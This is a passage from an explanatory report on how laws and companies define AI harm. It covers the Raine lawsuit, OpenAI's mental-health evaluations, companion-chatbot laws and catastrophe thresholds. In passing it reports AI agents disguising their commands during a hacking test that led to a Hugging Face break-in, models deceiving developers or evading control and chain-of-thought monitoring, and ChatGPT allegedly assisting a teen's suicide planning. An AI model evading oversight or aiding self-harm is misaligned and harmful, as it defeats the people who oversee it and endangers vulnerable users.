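The sale also raised a privacy problem. People had told these chatbots very private things, and the records were now among a bankrupt company's assets. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the sale of users' data, and that the company's standard sale contract included none of them. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies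 that it is selling to a data buyer. Chat histories will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, but the accounts of under-18s will not.

### Adam Raine and OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California state court on 26 August 2025, the first suit of its kind against the company. They allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people close to him and then "validated, encouraged and assisted" him in planning his suicide (press release from the plaintiffs' side, Tech Justice Law Project, *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning*, 2025). They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). Their lawyer accuses OpenAI of rushing a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market.

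OpenAI replied in court that November, calling the death a tragedy but arguing that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

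Both accounts could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline 100 times and still help with a suicide plan at other points in the same months. His earlier suicidal thoughts are evidence against ChatGPT being the original cause of his distress. But they don't rule out that it affected what he did, and someone already at risk may be more easily influenced.

Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI also invoked "misuse" and the limits on its liability. But the user was the person who died, which makes the case closer to what the engineering standards call "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A distressed teenager confiding in a chatbot is at least as foreseeable as a child climbing on a shelf.

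The case was still under way in January 2026, as was one over the death of a 23-year-old graduate student in Texas, according to Fortune (2026). In late 2026 families were in a San Francisco courtroom, trying to establish that the law can hold OpenAI responsible for deaths (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta.

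### New tests for distress and reliance

A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to its slower reasoning models, which follow safety rules more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). The company changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and published test results later that month in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

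OpenAI already tested its models on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It has now expanded the standard tests it runs before releasing a model to include other mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, as well as emotional reliance. It distinguishes emotional reliance from healthy use by signs that someone is attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or their own well-being.

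For each subject, OpenAI wrote a guide to good and bad replies. If a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, for example, the model should take the fear seriously without confirming the belief, and suggest talking to a doctor or a friend. OpenAI then collected more than 1,000 conversations per subject, chosen because they tend to draw bad replies, and had an automated grader check the model's replies against the guide.

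The table gives the results from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors contributed to the work by writing ideal answers, rating replies or advising on the approach.

| | Psychosis, mania and similar | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in poor replies in real use, August to October | 65% | 65% | About 80% |
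| Replies that passed the automated test, August model | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Replies that passed the automated test, October model | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fall in poor replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The first row is the source of OpenAI's headline claim that it cut poor replies by 65% to 80%. OpenAI does not give the rate it started from. A 65% fall could mean that poor replies went from 10% of these conversations to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%, which is a large difference with so many users. OpenAI also counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its own guides as poor, so the category includes clumsy answers as well as dangerous ones.

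The clinicians' judgement is the better evidence because it doesn't depend on an automated grader, and it shows a smaller improvement. But the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model, so their figures can't be compared directly with the others. They also agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of replies, when random yes-or-no answers would agree on half. All four measures cover only what ChatGPT writes, so they don't show whether users got help.

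### A tiny rate and a large number

OpenAI also estimated that, in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It estimated that 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

OpenAI calls such conversations extremely rare, and as a share of use they are. But ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, as TechBriefly (2025) notes:

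- suicidal planning or intent: 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week
- psychosis or mania: 800 million × 0.0007 = 560,000 people a week
- emotional attachment: 800 million × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people a week

The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. By September 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users. If the rate stayed the same, the first figure would be at least 1.5 million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the rate has changed.

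False alarms could account for part of these totals. Suppose that 800,000 users discuss suicidal plans in a week, and that OpenAI's detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users. That adds about 400,000 people, bringing the total to 1.2 million, or 0.15% of users. A third of the people flagged would not have been at risk. The error rate is invented, but OpenAI acknowledges that catching enough real cases means accepting some false alarms.

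More importantly, these are signs of distress, not injuries caused by ChatGPT. In government surveys, about 5% of American adults say they seriously thought about suicide in the past year. Any service with 800 million people will have many such people among its users, even if it has no effect on them.

If ChatGPT's replies caused one in 1,000 of those 1.2 million people to die, that would be 1,200 deaths, which is close to the scale that OpenAI's framework calls severe. But the replies could instead prevent as many deaths, and OpenAI's figures don't show which effect they have.

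### Trials of chatbots and mental health

To measure the effect, researchers need to compare similar people who use chatbots differently. In 2025 Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published a four-week trial with 981 adults, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

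People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they spent less time with other people. This result drew the most attention, but it is a correlation, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation and let participants choose how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonely, or lonely people may talk to chatbots more. The assigned conditions had smaller and more mixed effects. Compared with open-ended conversations, for instance, personal ones made people slightly lonelier but tended to make them less dependent. Because everyone in the trial had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having none would have been better.

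Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, some of them at the British AI Security Institute, ran larger month-long trials with 3,532 people, varying how strongly a model behaved as though it wanted a relationship. Some people became attached, most of all to models that behaved this way to a moderate degree, but the conversations had no discernible benefit for their mental or social health. A company that tuned its chatbot to be as appealing as possible could therefore make users attached to it without making them feel better.

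A chatbot designed as treatment did better. At Dartmouth College, Michael Heinz and colleagues gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder four weeks with Therabot, a chatbot they had built on examples of good therapy, and put 104 others on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for safety. Among people with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by about six points with Therabot and by less than three without it. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can exaggerate a treatment's apparent benefit. The result shows that a supervised chatbot can help, but it is weak evidence about how a general-purpose chatbot affects a teenager who uses it alone.

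None of these trials could detect an effect on suicide. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, a trial would need to follow roughly 168,000 people in each group for a year, and no ethics board would approve withholding safeguards to compare deaths. Evidence about deaths will have to come from health records or from chat histories like those in the lawsuits. Chat histories show what a chatbot wrote, but not what the person would have done without it.

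### ChatGPT for teenagers

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for the accounts of 13- to 17-year-olds. The American advocacy group Common Sense Media had already found four leading chatbots unsafe for teenagers seeking mental health support. On 7 October its research arm rated the new version an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT until it was fit for them.

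For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, testers posing as teenagers sent more than 4,000 messages, about half before the launch and half after. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 messages about mental health called for a referral to a helpline, a professional or some other medical service.

| Replies to those 201 messages | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
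| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Gave any crisis or medical referral | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall from 77% to 74% is about six replies, which could easily be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. Hotline referrals fell by about 20 replies, which is harder to attribute to chance. But the teen settings may not be the cause, because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The institute also did not measure how closely its reviewers agreed with one another.

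The institute rates each harm by its severity and likelihood, much as engineers do, but it sets a fixed limit for the worst harms. A product must give a referral in at least 95% of the cases that warrant one, and for suicide and self-harm ChatGPT did so in 88% in both rounds. In these tests ChatGPT did not directly help with suicide or self-harm, and the reviewers judged many of its replies clinically sound. The worst rating therefore came mainly from its failure to offer help, whereas the Raines accuse it of actively assisting their son. An hour of scripted testing may not reproduce what happens over months of real conversation.

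The sharpest dispute is about alerts to parents. Testers set up more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, explicitly described suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour, and triggered no alerts. OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have finished before the parental controls took effect, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). It told the institute that accounts must first be linked for about three hours. The institute found that some accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not, but it did not report how many, which would largely settle the dispute. Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, which if anything makes the harsh verdict more credible.

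### Laws on companion chatbots

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and most characters in video games. A general assistant such as ChatGPT could fall within this definition, because it depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it.

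The law doesn't set a threshold of deaths or losses. It names particular dangers and requires a precaution against each:

- Suicide and self-harm: an operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a published procedure for preventing content that encourages them and for referring users at risk to crisis services.
- Deception: if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator has to make clear that it is artificial.
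- Harm to minors: when the operator knows a user is under 18, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that they are not talking to a person, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

The list does not include emotional dependence as a separate harm, although the reminders are plainly meant to address it. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

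From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. The count will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the company has more users, or if its detector has improved. The count alone also won't measure whether the referrals helped anyone.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, is narrower. It requires operators of AI companions to have a procedure for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to remind all users, not only minors, that they are not talking to a human.

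California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which defined harm much more broadly. It would have prohibited offering children any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence, drug use or disordered eating, or put agreement with the child ahead of the facts or the child's safety. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243, arguing that such broad restrictions might amount to a total ban for minors. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced its own ban for minors, as Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

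## Laws that define catastrophe in deaths and dollars

Newsom signed SB 53, a California law about catastrophes involving the most powerful AI models, two weeks before he signed the state's law on companion chatbots. SB 53 defines a catastrophe by the number of people hurt, the money lost and what the model did. The chatbot law names particular dangers to individual users and has no minimum amount of harm.

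### More than 50 people or more than $1 billion

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

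- provides expert-level help in making or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

An incident can therefore meet a law's threshold for deaths or damage and still not count as a catastrophe. Suppose air traffic controllers rely on a frontier model that misreads a flight plan, and two airliners collide, killing 300 people. The FAA considers a failure catastrophic if it kills two or more people. Under SB 53, this crash would probably not be a catastrophe, because it involved no weapon, no listed crime and no escape from control.

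The law counts a serious injury the same as a death. Its two thresholds, 50 casualties and $1 billion, work out to $20 million per casualty, while those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework work out to about $100 million per death. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as lost property. A risk only has to be foreseeable and material, and the definition gives no figure for how likely it must be.

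Under this law, a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but the law doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, with the same three causes and exclusions. New York's appears in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and Illinois's appears in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. New York's governor signed the rewritten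 act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

### How the line moved

California's first attempt was SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, exactly a year before he signed SB 53. Both SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), used the term "critical harm".

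| Law | People | Money | Must one incident cause it? | Causes that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, except for CBRN weapons | No | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; serious crimes by a model with limited human oversight; other harms of comparable severity |
| RAISE Act, first version | At least 100 dead or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No | CBRN weapons; serious crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
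| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattacks and four kinds of crime; evading control |
| EU AI Act | No number | No sum | No | Any, if the risk is specific to the most capable general-purpose models |

An earlier draft of SB 53 also set a higher threshold, at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The legislature's findings at the start of the final law don't explain why it chose 50.

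Other changes made the definition narrower, even though the lower number looks stricter. SB 1047 covered a "series" of cyberattacks and harm that people caused with a model's "precise instructions". The later laws require a single incident, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acted without meaningful supervision or had escaped control.

The definition also has weaker consequences in the current laws than in the earlier bills. Both SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Now the definition mainly determines which dangers a company has to write about. New York also cut its maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

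Legislators also had to decide how much a model must contribute to a harm for the law to cover it. An early version of SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, which is similar to what an uplift trial measures. SB 53 instead excludes information that people can find in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing out that a competitor's chatbot gives them too.

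### When one injury is enough

The three state laws have a second, lower threshold for incidents that companies must report. These "critical safety incidents" include losing control of a frontier model or having a model stolen, if even one person is injured as a result. California gives companies 15 days to report, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If somebody is in imminent danger, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

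A company may also have to report an incident in which a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody was hurt. The deception has to show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The break-in at Hugging Face arguably fits, because some of OpenAI's agents disguised their commands during a test that measured hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool a grader or another company's defences. Outsiders may never learn how California classified the incident, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. From January 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries without company names.

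### Europe's mixture of type and severity

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has no threshold in deaths or money. Its Article 3 defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, almost exactly as ISO/IEC do.

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and can spread at scale. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because they could damage people's health, safety or basic rights, a country's security, or "the society as a whole". Recital 110, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives examples that range from major accidents to false or discriminatory content. The definition therefore includes harms that Britain removed from its institute's remit and that the American state laws do not mention.

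A company can't easily test a model against "society as a whole", so the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice. It came out on 10 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

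The Code's chapter on safety and security requires every signatory to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is. It can express the result as a matrix, either in words such as "unlikely" and "high" or in percentages and euros. It then compares the model with capability tiers it defined in advance and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

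A company must therefore always examine the four named types of risk, and what it does next depends on their severity and probability. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and non-discrimination. After examining these, a company can conclude that they aren't systemic for its model, but it can't do so for the four named risks. Neither the Act nor the Code sets how much risk is acceptable.

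### From psychological harm to significant harm

The AI Act also bans some uses of AI outright. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 proposed to prohibit systems that use subliminal techniques to distort a person's behaviour in a way likely to cause "physical or psychological harm". The final Act extends the ban to deliberately manipulative and deceptive techniques, and replaces "physical or psychological harm" with "significant harm".

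The final text replaced the draft's limit on the type of harm with a threshold for its severity. If a chatbot manipulates a pensioner into handing over her savings, the financial loss can be enough under the final text, whereas the draft would have required her lawyers to show that she suffered psychologically. If a chatbot's manipulation only leaves a user anxious for an evening, the draft might have covered it, but the final text almost certainly doesn't.

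An explanatory passage in the Act still lists serious effects on psychological health among the harms that the ban covers, along with physical and financial effects. Unlike the draft, the final ban also applies to a system that has a manipulative effect even if nobody intended it.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of people without their consent. Legislators cited "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to the victims. The ban has no threshold, so it applies even when there is only one victim.

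### Three invented incidents

Three hypothetical cases show how much a law's coverage depends on the details. Here, a law "catches" an incident if it requires the AI company to plan for that kind of event or to report it.

In the first case, a cyberattack costs $2 billion. If a criminal gang directs the attack and uses a frontier model to write the code, the three state laws don't treat it as a catastrophe, however large the damage, because their clause about models helping people covers only CBRN weapons. If an AI agent carries out the attack without supervision, the cause qualifies, and the next question is whether the losses meet the dollar threshold.

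Suppose the $2 billion consists of $900 million in ruined equipment and stolen money, $600 million in lost business and a $500 million fall in share prices. The fall in share prices is excluded. The equipment and stolen money alone are under the threshold, but adding the lost business brings the total to $1.5 billion, which is above it. A court would therefore have to decide whether lost business is a loss of property. If the agent hit ten companies over a month, the court would also have to decide whether that was one incident.

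SB 1047 would also have covered the gang's attack if it hit critical infrastructure and the model gave precise instructions. In the EU, cyber offence is one of the Code's four named risks, whether or not a person directs it. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure there as a "serious incident".

In the second case, investigators link a chatbot to 60 separate suicides over a year. The total exceeds 50, but the state laws on catastrophic risk still don't apply, because the deaths come from 60 incidents rather than one and none of the three causes fits. California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime from murder. The first version of New York's law had no single-incident rule and covered a wider range of crimes, but it required 100 casualties. SB 1047 might have applied if a court accepted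 that 60 deaths over a year are "mass casualties" and that the chatbot's conduct would be a crime if a person did it.

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes one that "directly or indirectly" leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health. A single suicide can therefore qualify, and the Code gives signatories ten days to report a death. The chatbot's maker would still dispute whether the chatbot led to the death, as OpenAI does in the Raine case. California and New York have separate laws on companion chatbots that address the risk of suicide and require precautions even if no one has died.

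In the third case, a biased system wrongly denies benefits to 100,000 people. Something similar happened in the Netherlands, where the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare benefits, using a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. If each person loses $12,000, the total is $1.2 billion, above the American threshold. The US Supreme Court has also compared welfare benefits to property. But the state laws still exclude this case, because it involves no weapon, listed crime or escape from control, and a scoring tool is unlikely to be a frontier model.

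The EU does cover it, mostly through a different part of the Act. The Act lists systems that decide who gets public benefits as high-risk, and their makers have to check the data for bias and allow for human oversight. A breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights also counts as a serious incident, even if nobody is physically hurt. However, the EU has postponed the main rules for these systems until December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late.

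| | AI agent's $2 billion cyberattack | Gang's $2 billion cyberattack with AI help | 60 suicides | 100,000 people denied benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | Yes, if one incident destroys or takes more than $1 billion in property | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act, first version | Yes | No | No | No |
| SB 1047 | Probably | If it hits critical infrastructure and the model gave precise instructions | Possibly | No |
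| EU AI Act and Code | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the chatbot contributed | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |

### One company, two definitions

In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both California's law and the EU Code. It covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which remains in use, starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. If these mean at least 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, OpenAI's own threshold is 40 times the legal one for deaths and 200 times for money.

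OpenAI mentions only deaths, whereas SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An accident that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the legal threshold but not OpenAI's figure. OpenAI's definition could still cover such an accident because it uses the word "including".

This large drop in the threshold seems to have changed very little for weapons and cyberattacks, though it might have been expected to bring many more models under strict rules. The second and third tiers in the new framework repeat the High and Critical levels of the old one almost word for word. In both documents, for example, OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A company can test for that ability, but it can't determine by testing whether the resulting attack would kill 60 people or 6,000.

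The Code's list of risk types made more difference, because it required OpenAI to include loss of control and harmful manipulation, neither of which is a tracked category in the Preparedness Framework. Loss of control now has three tiers, and a model at the second can reliably evade several methods of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring.

But OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory", and it has not worked out any for manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release is a better defence against influence operations than testing beforehand. This may be right, but it means that there is still no test result for manipulation, a risk named in law, that would hold back a model's release.

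### Objections to the thresholds

One complaint is that the numbers are arbitrary. The AI involved is no different whether an attack has 50 victims or 51, and two states moved from 100 to 50 within a year. The usual reply is that all legal limits, including speed limits, are arbitrary in this way, and that companies need a definite line to plan around. That is reasonable, but the thresholds are less precise in practice than they look, because companies apply them to forecasts and nobody can forecast an attack's toll accurately enough to tell 50 victims from 51.

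The single-incident requirement is harder to defend, because under it 51 deaths in one afternoon count as a catastrophe and 5,000 deaths over a year do not. Supporters can answer that other laws deal with gradual harm. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that the RAISE Act is unusual in targeting catastrophes. Having separate laws lets each one require suitable precautions, but people are protected from gradual harm only where the other laws exist. An Illinois legislator proposed a single bill, HB 4705, to cover both frontier developers and the protection of children from chatbots.

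Newsom objected to SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the public could get a false sense of security. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, has the same limit of 10²⁶ operations. Defenders of this limit can argue that a developer knows how much computing power it plans to use, while nobody knows in advance how dangerous a model will be. The legislature conceded part of his objection in the law, finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

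California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, but it doesn't have to review the figures of 50 people and $1 billion or the list of causes. SB 1047 would at least have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation.

Critics worry more about enforcement than about the definition. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. Illinois answered part of this criticism by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. The auditor will check whether a company followed the law and its own framework, but the company still decides what level of danger requires action.

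A severity threshold can also protect companies. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms" if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. Because the protection covered only critical harms, a company that qualified for it might still have had to pay for smaller accidents.

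### The bills in Congress

No federal law sets a threshold like California's. By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce that could have models tested and block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would grant the power to block models without setting binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, a rule that could cover the agents that broke into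 Hugging Face.

A regulator with the power to block a model would have to decide how much risk is tolerable, a decision that the state laws leave to the companies. The proposals would therefore restore something like the ban on release that California's governor vetoed and New York removed. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

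## Should severity or type of harm organise safety work?

California has one law that applies to the suicide of a single chatbot user and another with a threshold of more than 50 casualties, and both count as AI safety in the broad sense. Fearnley and Habli explain this breadth with "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for how words about harm gradually cover more. A word can creep sideways, to new kinds of harm, or downwards, to milder ones. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant children deliberately and repeatedly picking on somebody weaker. It later spread sideways to offices and the internet, and downwards to single or unintended acts.

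Fearnley and Habli argue that "safety" has expanded beyond the engineers' definition, which covers unacceptable risks to health, property and the environment. It now includes other types of harm, such as existential risk and systemic injustice (biased lending, for example), and less severe harms, such as anxiety and low mood. They think changes in the technology drove much of this expansion, but don't take a position on whether it is an improvement.

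The evidence for downward creep is fairly good. Researchers have proposed mental health tests for chatbots, and OpenAI now runs some of these. But one of Fearnley and Habli's examples is out of date. They quote the EU AI Act's draft provision on manipulation, which covered only certain types of harm. The final version instead covers harm that is severe enough, whatever its type.

Thresholds for catastrophe have risen. The US military calls one death catastrophic, California requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires thousands. These thresholds determine which harms trigger particular rules, so the harms that get the strictest treatment have become more extreme. The word "safety" has still become broader, and OpenAI continues to describe its work on lesser harms as safety work.

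Existential risk fits the account least well. Fearnley and Habli treat it as an addition to safety, but Yampolskiy was already writing about extinction when he proposed "AI safety engineering", and Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". The concept expanded to include extinction if its history starts with the engineers' standards, but if it starts with Yampolskiy, extinction came first and broken vases, bias and loneliness were added later.

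Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gives a third version in the journalist Reed Albergotti's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024). She says that academics and the trust and safety teams at technology companies always defined safety broadly, and that the British institute tried to narrow it.

Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. That comparison can show that AI researchers use the word "safety" more broadly than engineers do, but not that they once used it as engineers do and later moved away from that usage. The history also doesn't settle which harms should come first, since a harm added to the list recently could still be the most important.

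### Starting with the worst

The case for ranking by severity is strongest for extinction, and Bostrom quantified it in 2013. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, then 10⁹ × 10⁹ / 100 = 10¹⁶ people could still live. Cutting the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation, which few other safety measures could match.

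A more modest argument is that governments and companies can study only a few dangers closely, and should take more care over mistakes they can't reverse. A bank can retrain a biased lending model and compensate the people it turned down. Nobody can do anything comparable after extinction, which is why Bostrom thought trial and error could not work against it.

Bostrom's calculation justifies too much. Because 10¹⁶ is so large, almost any project that might prevent extinction outweighs a guaranteed benefit to people alive today, even if nobody can tell whether the project lowers the risk by 10⁻⁸ or raises it. The calculation also counts people who would never exist if the catastrophe happened, and some philosophers deny that failing to bring people into existence harms them.

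The argument from irreversibility isn't specific to large harms either. A suicide is permanent, whereas an hour-long national power cut is large but temporary.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, defends learning from experience. Aircraft inspections became strict through decades of studying failures, and she expects AI standards could develop similarly. She also thinks visible improvements now would build support for work on extinction later. This is a good plan for dangers that are preceded by smaller warnings, and the Hugging Face break-in may have been one such warning. It would not help if the first serious failure left no chance to recover, the case that worried Bostrom.

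### Two hazards with the same expected deaths

Suppose one hazard is certain to kill 2,000 people every year, one at a time, as bad medical advice from chatbots might. Another has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of killing two million people at once, as an engineered virus might, and otherwise kills nobody. The expected annual deaths are equal, because 2,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 2,000. Over a century, the medical advice kills 200,000 people, while the virus has about a 90% chance of never appearing (0.999¹⁰⁰).

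If a threshold applies to each incident separately, only the virus meets it. Under California's SB 53, the deaths from medical advice count as 2,000 separate incidents, each far below the threshold of 50. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could count the medical advice as severe, because its definition of severe harm, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), doesn't require a single incident.

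Engineers have two measures for this difference. Khlaaf and Myers West's *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* defines individual risk as one person's chance of dying in a year, and societal risk as the chance of an event that kills many people. In a country of 340 million, either hazard gives the average person about a 6-in-a-million chance of dying each year, so only the measure of societal risk distinguishes them. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the analysis of such risks, proposed an upper limit of 100 in a million for nuclear power. Both hazards would meet that limit but exceed the much lower target he proposed for design.

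Fearing the virus more is reasonable, because two million deaths at once could overwhelm hospitals and bring down a government, causing further deaths that the calculation omits. But investigators could roughly count the deaths from medical advice, while the 1-in-1,000 figure is a guess about something that has never happened. The table shows the results if that guess is ten times too high or too low.

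| Yearly chance of the virus | Expected deaths a year | Compared with 2,000 certain deaths | Chance of 50 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20,000 | Ten times as many | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,000 | The same | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 200 | A tenth as many | 99.5% |

Estimates of catastrophic risk can easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Carlsmith's estimate of existential risk ranges from 0.3% to 21% when only two of its six probabilities change. People would be slow to correct such an error from experience, because 50 years without a catastrophe are almost as likely when the annual risk is 1 in 1,000 as when it is 1 in 10,000.

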